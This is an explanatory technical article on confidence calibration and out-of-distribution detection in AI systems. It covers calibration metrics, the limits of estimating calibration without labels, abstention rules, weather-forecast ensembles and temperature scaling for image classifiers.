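# Confidence calibration, ground truth and out-of-distribution detection in AI systems

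## What calibration means and why it needs known outcomes

Many AI systems attach a probability, called the confidence, to each answer. An image classifier returns "cat" with 0.93, a weather model puts the chance of rain at 70%, and a chat model will write that it is 90% sure if asked. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right. In a well-calibrated system, about nine in ten answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right, and about six in ten of those with a confidence of 0.6. A system that is right less often than its confidence implies is overconfident, and one that is right more often is underconfident.

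The comparison needs ground truth, meaning the correct answer or the actual outcome. A known answer of this kind is called a label. Test sets come with labels, but deployed systems often run without them. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, gives the usual reasons: outcomes arrive weeks later or never, some questions have no single right answer, and people write new questions faster than anyone can build labelled test sets for them. Out-of-distribution detection scores how unfamiliar an input looks, which requires no outcome, so it might help when labels are missing. How much it can help depends on a few definitions and on one fairly simple argument about what cannot be learned from unlabelled data.

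### Calibration and ranking

The usual formal definition appears in Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. A classifier takes an input and returns a predicted class $\hat{Y}$ with a confidence $\hat{P}$. If $Y$ is the true class, perfect calibration means

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

No finite test set lets anyone compute this exactly, because confidence varies continuously and a given value may occur only once. So researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence (0.8 to 0.9, 0.9 to 1.0 and so on) and compare, inside each bin, the average confidence with the share of right answers. A plot of that comparison is a reliability diagram, and a perfectly calibrated system traces its diagonal. The expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the plot down to one number:

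$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence.

Discrimination is a different property: how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. The common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simpler reading than its name suggests. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random; AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. (In out-of-distribution detection the same measure applies to a different pair: an unfamiliar input and a familiar one.)

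The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower values are better. The table shows how the measures differ, using three sets of confidence scores for the same 200 answers. The answers are split into two batches of 100, and the system gets 80 right in the easy batch and 20 right in the hard one.

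| Scores | Easy batch (80 right) | Hard batch (20 right) | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.80 |
| Inflated | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.445 | 0.423 | 0.80 |
| Flat | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.50 |

The inflated scores exceed the accuracy by 0.19 in the easy batch and by 0.70 in the hard one, and the average of those gaps is the ECE of 0.445. They still rank the answers as well as the matched scores do, because AUROC depends only on order and 0.99 is above 0.90 just as 0.80 is above 0.20. A user can therefore use either set to choose the less reliable half of the answers to send to a colleague, but anyone who expects answers scored 0.90 to be right 90% of the time will find that four in five are wrong. The flat scores are perfectly calibrated but don't help distinguish good answers from bad ones.

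The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is best when the forecaster states its true probability. The algebra is short. If the true chance is $q$ and the forecaster states $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

Only the first term depends on $p$, and it vanishes when $p = q$, so any other value of $p$ makes the expected score worse. Log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the system gave to what actually happened, has the same property; Guo and colleagues cite the standard result that only the true distribution minimises it in expectation. ECE, however, is zero for both the flat and the matched scores, which is a good reason not to report it alone.

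### Two worlds with the same scores

Every measure in that table uses labels. Suppose a deployed system answers 1,000 unlabeled inputs and gives each answer a confidence of 0.9. With these same scores, the ECE would be 0 if 900 of the answers were right and 0.3 if 600 were right.

Without labels, a monitor could record the inputs, the answers, the confidence scores, the activations inside the network, the agreement between repeated runs, and the distance of each input from the training data. These records are identical in both worlds, because the worlds differ only in which answers are correct. Any procedure that uses only these records must therefore return the same estimate in both. An estimate of 0 is off by 0.3 in the world with 600 right answers, and an estimate of 0.3 is off by 0.3 in the world with 900. An estimate of 0.15 is off by 0.15 in both. More computing power does not help,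 and neither does more unlabelled data of the same kind.

The inputs have definite right answers, so only one of these worlds can be the real one, but the monitor's records are consistent with both. Ruling one out requires labels or an assumption that stands in for them.

Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, states the argument as a theorem and applies it to several popular label-free checks, including repeated sampling and using one language model to judge another. The preprint, by a single independent researcher, puts the worst-case error of any such estimate at 1/2 or more. That constant looks too high, because the proof lets accuracy exceed confidence by 1 everywhere, which is possible only where the stated confidence is 0. For answers given at 0.9 confidence, the largest possible gap is 0.9, when all of them are wrong. The same reasoning then gives a floor of 0.45, so the argument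 still holds with a smaller constant.

An older result of this kind concerns accuracy. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier in a new setting is identifiable only if some further assumption fixes how labels depend on inputs there. This holds even if the evaluator has perfect knowledge of the labelled data on which the system was built and of the inputs in the new setting, which is far more than anyone has in practice. The paper illustrates the result with overlapping bell curves, but it can also be shown with whole numbers.

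A camera in a factory flags parts as faulty. To keep the sums small, suppose that it records nothing about a part except whether it flagged it. In a labelled test of 1,000 parts, 500 are faulty, and the camera flags 450 of these along with 150 of the sound ones. A flag is therefore right 75% of the time and a pass 87.5% of the time, and the system reports those figures as its confidence. The camera then moves to another factory, where it flags 360 parts in 1,000. There are at least two ways to explain the drop:

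- Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but a given input is as likely to have a given label as before. Then 270 of the 360 flags are right, overall accuracy is 83%, and the confidence of 0.75 on a flag is still correct.
- Under label shift, the classes change in frequency but each class looks as it did before. If only 100 parts in 1,000 are now faulty, the camera flags 90 of them and 270 of the 900 sound ones, which again makes 360. Now 90 of the 360 flags are right, overall accuracy is 72%, and the 0.75 should be 0.25.

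The unlabelled data fit both accounts equally well. An engineer who knows that the new factory differs only in making fewer faulty parts can use that knowledge in place of labels to rule out covariate shift and correct the numbers. Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023) make this assumption in *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*, where their estimator reweights the old labelled data to match the new class frequencies. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) relies instead on a reference model that is already approximately calibrated. Its appendix also reports how many labels it would take to find out which of two models is better calibrated, and the average is below 200 in eight of nine settings. Needing so few labels suggests that it is often better to collect a small labelled sample than to rely on a strong assumption.

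Methods that rely on assumptions can work well in practice. After presenting their impossibility result, Garg and colleagues propose a method that predicts accuracy from the share of new inputs whose confidence exceeds a threshold. They fit the threshold on old labelled data, and on their benchmarks the estimates are two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. They also say that the method must fail on some kinds of distribution shift.

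Unlabelled answers can never confirm calibration, but they can sometimes refute it. Suppose a user separately asks a system whether A holds and whether A fails for each input, and it always gives both a probability of 0.9. Exactly one is true of each input, so their frequencies must add up to 1. The stated probabilities add up to 1.8, so the system must be miscalibrated. Kato turns this idea into lower bounds on calibration error and tests four predictors on two data sets in a preregistered study. All seven bounds that the study set out to confirm were positive, ranging from 0.029 to 0.194. But a system whose answers are always logically consistent passes every such check, even if they are unrelated to the truth, so Kato reads a bound of zero as "not refuted".

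When a second model or a single human annotator marks the answers, the marks are labels with an unknown error rate, so they can't establish the true calibration error by themselves. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives an example in which two accounts of one annotator's mistakes produce the same data, but the true calibration error is 1/8 under one account and 5/32 under the other. The difference is small in this example, but more marks from the same annotator would never remove it.

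### How many labels it takes

With trustworthy labels the two worlds are easy to tell apart. Draw 50 of the 1,000 answers at random and check them: about 45 should be right in one world and about 30 in the other. Finer distinctions cost more. The standard formula for the number of labels that fixes an accuracy $p$ to within a margin $E$, at 95% confidence, is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{E^2}.$$

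For an accuracy near 90% and a margin of 3 percentage points, this gives $3.84 \times 0.09 / 0.0009$, or about 384 labels for one confidence level. A reliability diagram with ten bins needs a comparable number in every bin, and more in the middle of the scale, where an accuracy of 50% requires 1,067 labels for the same margin.

Claims near certainty need the most labels to check. At 99% accuracy, the formula gives only 42 labels for a margin of 3 points, but that margin is too wide to distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 3%. If the margin is instead three tenths of the error rate, as in the first calculation, the requirement rises to about 4,200 labels at 99% accuracy and about 42,600 at 99.9%. Even with a perfect record, it takes roughly 3,000 right answers to support a claim that the error rate is below 0.1%.

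The number of labels thus grows roughly in proportion to one over the error rate. Better systems are harder to audit because their rare errors take longer to find. Wang derives the same scaling for detecting miscalibration as large as the error rate, and shows that estimating ECE across the whole range of confidence takes a number of labels that grows with the square of one over the error rate. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions, Wang estimates in the preprint that calibration differences below about 0.028 cannot be distinguished from noise, compared with about 0.006 for differences in accuracy.

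All of these figures depend on the labelled cases being a random sample of the cases that matter. If ten thousand labels all come from easy inputs, the system's accuracy on hard inputs is still unknown.

### When to answer and when to abstain

Miscalibration does harm when somebody acts on the reported confidence. The clearest example is abstention, where a system may decline to answer or hand the case to a person. The standard rule goes back to C. K. Chow in 1970. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer, and 0.2 for abstaining, perhaps to account for a specialist's time. If the chance of being right is $p$, the average penalty for answering is $1-p$. This is below 0.2 when $p$ is above 0.8, so the system should answer only then. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the general form, in which the abstention penalty $c(x)$ can vary by input and the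 threshold is $1-c(x)$.

Chow's rule uses true probabilities, but a deployed system has only its own confidence to use in their place. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers at 0.9 confidence, the system is above the 0.8 threshold, so it answers whether 900 or 600 of those answers would be right. Abstaining on all of them would give a total loss of 200, while answering gives a loss of 100 if 900 are right and 400 if 600 are right. The loss of 400 averages 0.4 per answer, compared with the 0.1 implied by the stated confidence. Users of the system with 600 right answers would have done better to send every case to the specialist.

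Not every calibration error has this effect. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls. If a model states 0.99 when the true probability is 0.85, the decision is the same at a threshold of 0.8. But if the cost of abstaining falls to, say, 0.05, the threshold rises to 0.95, and the same error makes the system answer when abstaining would cost less.

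A person often reads the confidence score and may learn to discount it. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 participants over 50 trials each. In each trial, participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence score, and judged whether the AI was right. The dot counts were equal, so the score was the only clue. The simulated AI was right half the time in every group. For one group, the experimenters shifted the AI's confidence scores upwards without changing how well they ranked right answers above wrong ones. That group accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers in the first ten trials and 19% in the last ten. In a group with unshifted scores, the rate fell from 48% to 18%.

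So people can quickly learn to correct for a machine's overconfidence. But the participants saw the correct result after every trial, and Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when ground truth comes late or not at all. In one group, high confidence signalled a wrong answer, and 44% of participants failed to learn this pattern even with full feedback.

### New, unsure or wrong

The available labels usually come from the past, and the inputs change. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a system and the data it receives in use. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2024) give the example of a self-driving car trained on the roads of San Francisco and then used in a snowy Boston winter. They note that a system that seems well calibrated in the laboratory is not guaranteed to stay so on data that differ meaningfully from its training data. Remedies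 such as temperature scaling, which rescales a network's confidence, also need labelled examples to learn the right correction.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than the training data, while an in-distribution input comes from the same one. Some OOD inputs, like the snowy road, still have a correct answer that the system could in principle give. A classifier whose only classes are cats and dogs, however, has no correct answer to give for a photograph of an aeroplane. Researchers call the appearance of such unknown classes semantic shift.

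A competence boundary is the limit beyond which a system's error rate on a task exceeds what its use allows. It depends on the system, the task and the tolerance, and finding it requires labelled data. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues took a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and brightened its test images. Accuracy was 93.7% on the originals, 80.4% at a brightness factor of two, 55.2% at three and 37.9% at four. If the use allows one error in five, as in the abstention example above, the boundary lies just past a factor of two. If it allows one in ten, the images at a factor of two are already outside the boundary. Whether those images count as out-of-distribution is a separate question, and the paper argues that it has no clear answer.

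People who worry about a deployed system often ask three things at once: whether the input is new, whether the system is unsure, and whether it is wrong. Comparing the input with the training data helps show whether it is new. The confidence score indicates how unsure the system is about its choice among the answers available to it. Only a label shows whether the answer is wrong. Because novelty, doubt and error often occur together, people may be tempted to use whichever is easiest to measure as a substitute for the others.

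A system's confidence does not reliably show whether an input resembles its training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe a classifier that wrongly labels an aeroplane as a cat or a dog with high confidence, because the picture happens to contain features that separate cats from dogs. An ambiguous picture of an animal can also leave the classifier unsure, although it has seen many like it. The paper argues that doubt over which label fits is a different quantity from doubt over whether the input belongs to the training distribution, and that no adjustment of the scoring formula turns one into the other.

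Engineers of safety-critical systems also ask whether a system is operating in the conditions it was designed for. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of monitor for software that finds the runway in camera images during landing. The first checks whether operating conditions, such as weather or position, are within the limits the designers specified. The second looks for inputs unlike the training images, even when the conditions are permitted. The third looks for signs that the model is about to fail, which can happen even on a clear day over a familiar type of runway.

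The brightened photographs show that detecting unfamiliar images is different from detecting errors. A monitor that rejected every image at twice the original brightness, because the training set contained nothing like it, would discard four correct answers for each error it caught. One that accepted every unaltered test image as familiar would miss all the classifier's errors on those images, about 6 in every 100.

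## Weather forecasting, where outcomes arrive every day

Few forecasters get labels as quickly or easily as those who predict the weather. A rain gauge shows by tomorrow night whether it rained tomorrow, and similar forecasts recur within weeks. The US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities to the public nationwide in 1965, according to *Probability Forecasting in Meteorology* (1984). A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain on 50 days a year at each of 20 stations collects 1,000 labels a year at that confidence level. But stations under the same rain front tend to get rain together, so those labels provide fewer than 1,000 independent checks.

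*Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) described three experiments with forecasters at four of the Service's offices. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) used routine and experimental probability forecasts of rain and of daily maximum and minimum temperatures, and concluded that forecasters can state such probabilities reliably. The forecasters could consult computer output, but the probabilities they issued were their own degrees of belief.

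### Splitting the Brier score

Calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative, like the flat scores in the earlier example. Allan Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score, from the early 1970s, measures calibration and informativeness separately. Group the days by stated probability. Suppose the forecaster stated $f_k$ on $n_k$ of the $n$ days, and that it rained on a share $\bar{o}_k$ of those days and on a share $\bar{o}$ of all days. Then

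$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k n_k (f_k - \bar{o}_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k n_k (\bar{o}_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Reliability is the term that measures calibration, and a lower value is better despite the name. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones, and a higher value is better. Uncertainty depends only on how often it rains, so the forecaster can't change it.

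Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on ten days and an 80% chance on another ten, and it rains on two of the first ten and six of the second. The overall frequency of rain is 8 in 20, or 0.4. The 20% forecasts match the observed frequency and the 80% forecasts are 0.2 too high, so reliability is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.2)^2 = 0.02$. The rain frequencies in the two groups, 0.2 and 0.6, each differ from the overall frequency by 0.2, so resolution is $(0.2)^2 = 0.04$. Uncertainty is $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$.

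| Forecasts for the same 20 days | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 80%, as issued | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 20% and 60%, after correction | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 40% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The overconfident forecaster still scores better than the perfectly calibrated one who says 40% every day. Replacing 80% with 60% removes the calibration error, but no relabelling can raise the resolution. Raising it requires better information about which days will be wet.

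### What feedback can guarantee

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid showed that it is surprisingly hard to justify making that correction along the way, even for someone who sees every outcome. His forecaster is coherent, which means they assign probabilities to every possible sequence of weather in a way that obeys the laws of probability. Each day the forecaster updates on everything that has happened so far. Days can be selected by any rule that doesn't use the day's own outcome, such as all days with a forecast near 30%, or all days after a wet one. Dawid proved that if the selection goes on forever, the forecaster must be certain that the gap between the average forecast and the share of rainy days among those selected will shrink to zero.

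A coherent forecaster is therefore sure of being calibrated, however bad the record looks. Suppose it has rained on only 20% of the many days given a 30% chance of rain. The forecaster already knew that record when arriving at the latest 30%, so lowering it to 20% would give one event two probabilities on the same information.

A forecaster can be certain of being calibrated and still not be. Dawid thought it doubtful, though not impossible, that some coherent system would be calibrated whatever the weather did. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) ruled this out with an invented climate in which the chance of rain depends on the forecast. After a forecast $x$ of up to 1/2, the chance of rain is $x + 1/2$; after a higher forecast, it is $1 - x$. It then rains on 80% of the days with a forecast of 30%, and on 20% of the days with a forecast of 80%. No forecast can match the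 chance of rain that follows it. Dawid's reply that year used a more extreme climate, in which it rains exactly when the forecast is below 1/2. Anyone who knew the forecasting rule could predict this weather perfectly, even though the rule's own forecasts would always be wrong.

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) shows that a forecaster who randomises can bring the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies as close together as anyone likes, against any opponent that can't see the random draw. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes this as a game in which the opponent, Nature, sees everything else the forecaster does. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (Foster, 1999) lists several proofs of the result, each with its own algorithm.

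In one version of the idea, the forecaster may say 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. For each value, the forecaster keeps a running surplus, which is the number of rainy days that received that forecast minus the number the forecast implied. The surplus can't be negative at 0% or positive at 100%. So either some value has a surplus of zero, and the forecaster uses it, or a value with a positive surplus is next to one with a negative surplus.

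If the surplus is +3 at 40% and −1 at 50%, the forecaster picks 40% with probability 1/4 and 50% with probability 3/4, in inverse proportion to the sizes of the surpluses. Rain would move the surplus at 40% further from zero and the one at 50% closer to it, and a dry day would do the opposite. With these probabilities the effects nearly cancel, and the sum of the squared surpluses, now 10, rises on average by 0.43 if it rains and by 0.38 if it doesn't. Over many days the error per forecast shrinks to within roughly the spacing of the scale, and a finer scale shrinks it further. Gupta and Ramdas prove that in general the error of randomised strategies can't fall faster than one over the square root of the number of days, so halving it takes four times as long.

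This procedure uses only past forecasts and outcomes, not clouds, air pressure or the season, so it would work equally well on coin tosses. In an example from Foster and Hart (2023), rain and sun alternate over six days, so a forecast of 50% every day is perfectly calibrated. But the forecast fails if we check only the days after a wet day, as Dawid allows, because it never rains on those days and the forecast is still 50%.

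### Ensembles that learn from past weather

Resolution has to come from knowledge of the atmosphere, and forecasting centres used to rely on physics simulations alone. An ensemble runs a simulation many times from slightly different starting conditions. If 15 of 50 runs produce rain, the forecast chance of rain is 30%. The usual benchmark is the ensemble run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

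Neural networks can now produce such ensembles much faster. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet, 2023) presented a model trained on decades of past weather that generates a 15-day global ensemble in 8 minutes. The model had greater skill than ECMWF's ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 targets. GenCast is a diffusion model, which turns random noise, step by step, into a plausible state of the atmosphere 12 hours ahead. It then feeds that state back in to produce the next one (*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, 2025). Repeating the process with new noise produces another member of the ensemble.

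ECMWF took a more direct route for its own machine-learned ensemble, which *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) describes. Its training loss is built on a proper scoring rule, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). This takes the squared error of the forecast probability that, say, the temperature stays below $z$, and adds it up over all values of $z$. For an ensemble with members $x_j$ and an outcome $y$, it comes to

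$$\text{CRPS} = \text{average of } |x_j - y| \; - \; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{average of } |x_j - x_l|.$$

The first term penalises members far from the outcome and the second rewards spread, so an ensemble bunched tightly around a wrong value scores badly. The model beat ECMWF's physics ensemble on most variables and lead times in forecasts up to about two weeks ahead.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tests calibration separately from forecast scores, because good scores don't guarantee it. The test uses temperatures over land in 2022. In a calibrated ensemble, the spread of the members matches the typical error of their average. The ratio of spread to error was only 0.65 to 0.7 for the physics ensemble at short lead times, which means it was overconfident, and close to 1 for GenCast and its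 successor WeatherNext 2. The table gives the paper's results for record-breaking heat. A ratio of observed to forecast records above 1 means that the model forecast too few records.

| Ensemble | Observed ÷ forecast records, 3 days ahead | Records hotter than every member |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physics | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| ECMWF physics, statistically corrected | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 0.94–0.96 | 11–21% |
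| WeatherNext 2 | 0.97 | 9–17% |

The last column counts only days on which a record was broken, so even a perfect ensemble would miss some records entirely. The statistical correction is a kind of recalibration from past outcomes that weather services use routinely, though Dawid called it incoherent. Here it overcorrected, so forecasts of record heat went from too few to too many.

Calibration on heat does not carry over to storms. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones. WeatherNext 2 located the storm better than the physics ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could score in 2025. To test calibration, they ranked the actual wind among the winds forecast by the ensemble's members, since every rank is equally likely in a calibrated ensemble. The actual wind fell outside the AI ensembles' range too often,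 which means the ensembles were too narrow, and it fell above the range more often than below, which means their winds were too weak.

The "actual" weather that most AI weather models learn from is itself an estimate. It comes from ERA5, a reanalysis in which ECMWF combines past observations with a physics model to cover the whole globe, including places without instruments. Chalumeau and colleagues point out that ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of cyclones, so a model could be perfectly calibrated against it and still be wrong about the winds that people in a storm's path experience. The physics ensemble's winds looked too strong compared with ERA5, probably because ERA5's winds were too weak.

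The choice of reference can also affect which forecast scores better. In their published comparison, GenCast's developers scored GenCast against ERA5 but scored ECMWF's ensemble against the starting states of ECMWF's own high-resolution forecasts. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) found that the ranking of single-valued forecasts for 2020 can reverse when only the reference changes. Wessel and colleagues therefore repeated their heat comparison with readings from weather stations, and the result held.

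### The storms left out of training

Daily outcomes provide little feedback on forecasts of weather that almost never happens. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) deliberately left strong storms out of the training data for FourCastNet, an early AI weather model. They used ERA5 data for 1979–2015 and removed every sample in which tropical sea-level pressure fell below 988 hectopascals. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, and this cut removed nearly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones and a quarter of the data. For a control set, they removed the same number of samples at random but kept the strong storms. They also used the full data and two sets that each lacked strong storms in only one ocean basin, and trained five models on each of the five sets.

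The test used 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, with 51 slightly different starting conditions for each. Models trained on strong storms followed the intensification fairly well, though they tended to make the storms too weak. Models trained without strong storms failed to follow it. All 255 of their forecasts for Hurricane Lee in 2023 had the storm weakening at first, and its pressure stayed above 980 hectopascals throughout the five days. In almost all the forecasts from models trained on strong storms, the pressure fell below 970 hectopascals, the study's threshold for Category 5.

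Treated as an ensemble, the 255 forecasts gave a Category 5 hurricane zero probability. Sun and colleagues stress that nothing in the output indicated that it was wrong. The usual scores didn't reveal the error either, because all versions were about equally accurate on ordinary global weather and on weak cyclones. Twenty Category 5 storms in six years also provide far too few labels for a reliability diagram.

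Out-of-distribution detection might have helped with the forecasts whose starting conditions already contained a strong storm. That input was unlike anything in training, and the model weakened the storm towards familiar values. But other forecasts began a day before the storm crossed the 988 threshold, when a monitor would have had only an ordinary cyclone to check. A simple check on the range of pressures would not have worked in either case, because the training data contained plenty of equally low pressures from storms outside the tropics, which have different dynamics.

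The models whose training data lacked strong storms from only one basin did much better, and they forecast intensification in that basin too. In follow-up work on extreme rainfall, Sun and colleagues report that other AI models can also forecast events that are new to one region but common elsewhere.

This transfer helps explain an apparent conflict in 2026 research. Zhang and colleagues found that AI models underestimate record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and interpreted this as a structural failure to extrapolate. Van Velthoven and colleagues object that those models are trained to issue a single forecast, the average of the possible outcomes, and even a perfect average underestimates extremes on days selected because they turned out extreme. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) splits the scores much as Murphy did and finds that AI and physics models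 carry similar information about extremes. Most of the difference in their rankings comes from miscalibration, which some scores penalize more than others.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on records set in 2022. The AI ensembles beat the physics ensemble on heat and cold at almost every lead time, even for records that broke the old one by a wide margin, but their advantage on wind faded as the records became more extreme. These were local records, and a temperature that is unprecedented in London may be routine in Seville. Sun and colleagues ran a harder test by removing strong tropical cyclones across the whole globe from the training data, but they tested only FourCastNet, a model much older than GenCast. They expect newer models to share its weakness because they learn in a similar way.

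*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It withheld 96 extreme rainstorms, including Hurricane Harvey, from the training data of a storm generator called StormGen. Given the initial rainfall of each withheld storm, StormGen produced storms longer and more intense than any in its training data. But the input also identified each storm as an extreme type, which a forecaster would not yet know from the first hours of rain.

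## Image classifiers when the pictures change

Weather forecasters can keep correcting their probabilities because they keep observing the weather they forecast. An image classifier usually gets its labels once, when people annotate a collection of photographs, and then runs on new photographs that nobody annotates. Corrections to its confidence fitted on the original labels work well as long as the new photographs resemble the old ones.

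In 2017, Guo and colleagues reported that image networks of the time were overconfident, although a 2005 study had found neural networks typically well calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the average confidence of a five-layer network of an older design was close to its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its confidence was far too high. Networks become overconfident partly because training minimises log loss. Even after a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, higher confidence in those answers lowers the loss further. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on those images rose.

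### Temperature scaling

A network computes a score for each class, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Temperature scaling first divides every logit by the same number $T$, the temperature. With logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ classes, the new confidence is

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

At $T = 1$ the probabilities don't change. A higher temperature moves them closer together, towards $1/K$ each. The class with the largest logit stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

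An engineer chooses $T$ by running the unchanged network on labelled images kept out of training and finding the temperature with the lowest log loss. Suppose a network tells cats from dogs, and on every labelled image it gives one animal a logit of 4 and the other a logit of 1. Softmax turns the difference of 3 into a confidence of $1/(1+e^{-3})$, or 0.95. If only 80% of the answers are right, log loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.80, which requires a difference of $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386$, so $T = 3/1.386 = 2.16$.

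Real images have many different logits, but the same temperature is applied to all of them. At $T = 2.16$, the confidence for an image with a logit difference of 6 falls from 0.998 to 0.94, whether or not the classifier is right about 94% of similar images. Guo and colleagues were surprised by how well this worked. The table gives some of their results.

| Images | Network | ECE before | ECE after |
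|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 110 layers | 4.6% | 0.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | 110 layers | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) | 152 layers | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| Bird species | 50 layers | 9.19% | 1.85% |
| Car models | 50 layers | 4.3% | 2.35% |

Matrix scaling, a more flexible correction, did much worse. It fits about 10,000 parameters for 100 classes, and it overfitted the 5,000 labelled images, raising the ECE of the CIFAR-100 network to 25.49%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still describes temperature scaling as the simplest and most effective correction to apply after training. But Guo and colleagues assumed that the training images, the labelled images used for fitting and the test images all came from the same distribution.

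### Blur, noise and other changes

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, dropped that assumption. They took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and distorted the test images in 16 ways, including blur and noise, at five intensities each. The distortions didn't change what the images showed, so the original labels remained valid and the researchers could compute ECE on all 80 distorted versions. They compared uncorrected networks, networks with a temperature fitted on clean images, and several other methods, including an ensemble that averages the probabilities of ten networks trained from different random starting points.

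For each method, the table gives the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of ECE across the distorted versions.

| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uncorrected | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| CIFAR-10, temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| CIFAR-10, ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, uncorrected | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| ImageNet, temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
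| ImageNet, ensemble | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling still gave better calibration than no correction on these photographs, but its calibration error rose sharply as the distortions got stronger. Ensembles stayed better calibrated, and five networks provided most of the benefit. If one network gives "cat" 0.95 and another gives "dog" 0.95, the average for each label is near 0.5, so disagreement lowers the confidence. Doubling the width of a single network brought no such improvement.

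Temperature scaling fitted to old labels can even make calibration worse. Ovadia and colleagues also tested a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, and shifted its data by randomly replacing categories in the records. The median ECE was 0.097 without correction and 0.113 with temperature scaling.

The cat-and-dog network helps explain why the correction decays. Suppose blur reduces the difference between the logits from 3 to 2 and the accuracy from 80% to 60%. With $T$ still at 2.16, the confidence falls to 0.72, which is still above the 60% accuracy. The right temperature for the blurred images is $2/\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or 4.93. To compute it, the engineer needs only one new number, the accuracy on blurred images.

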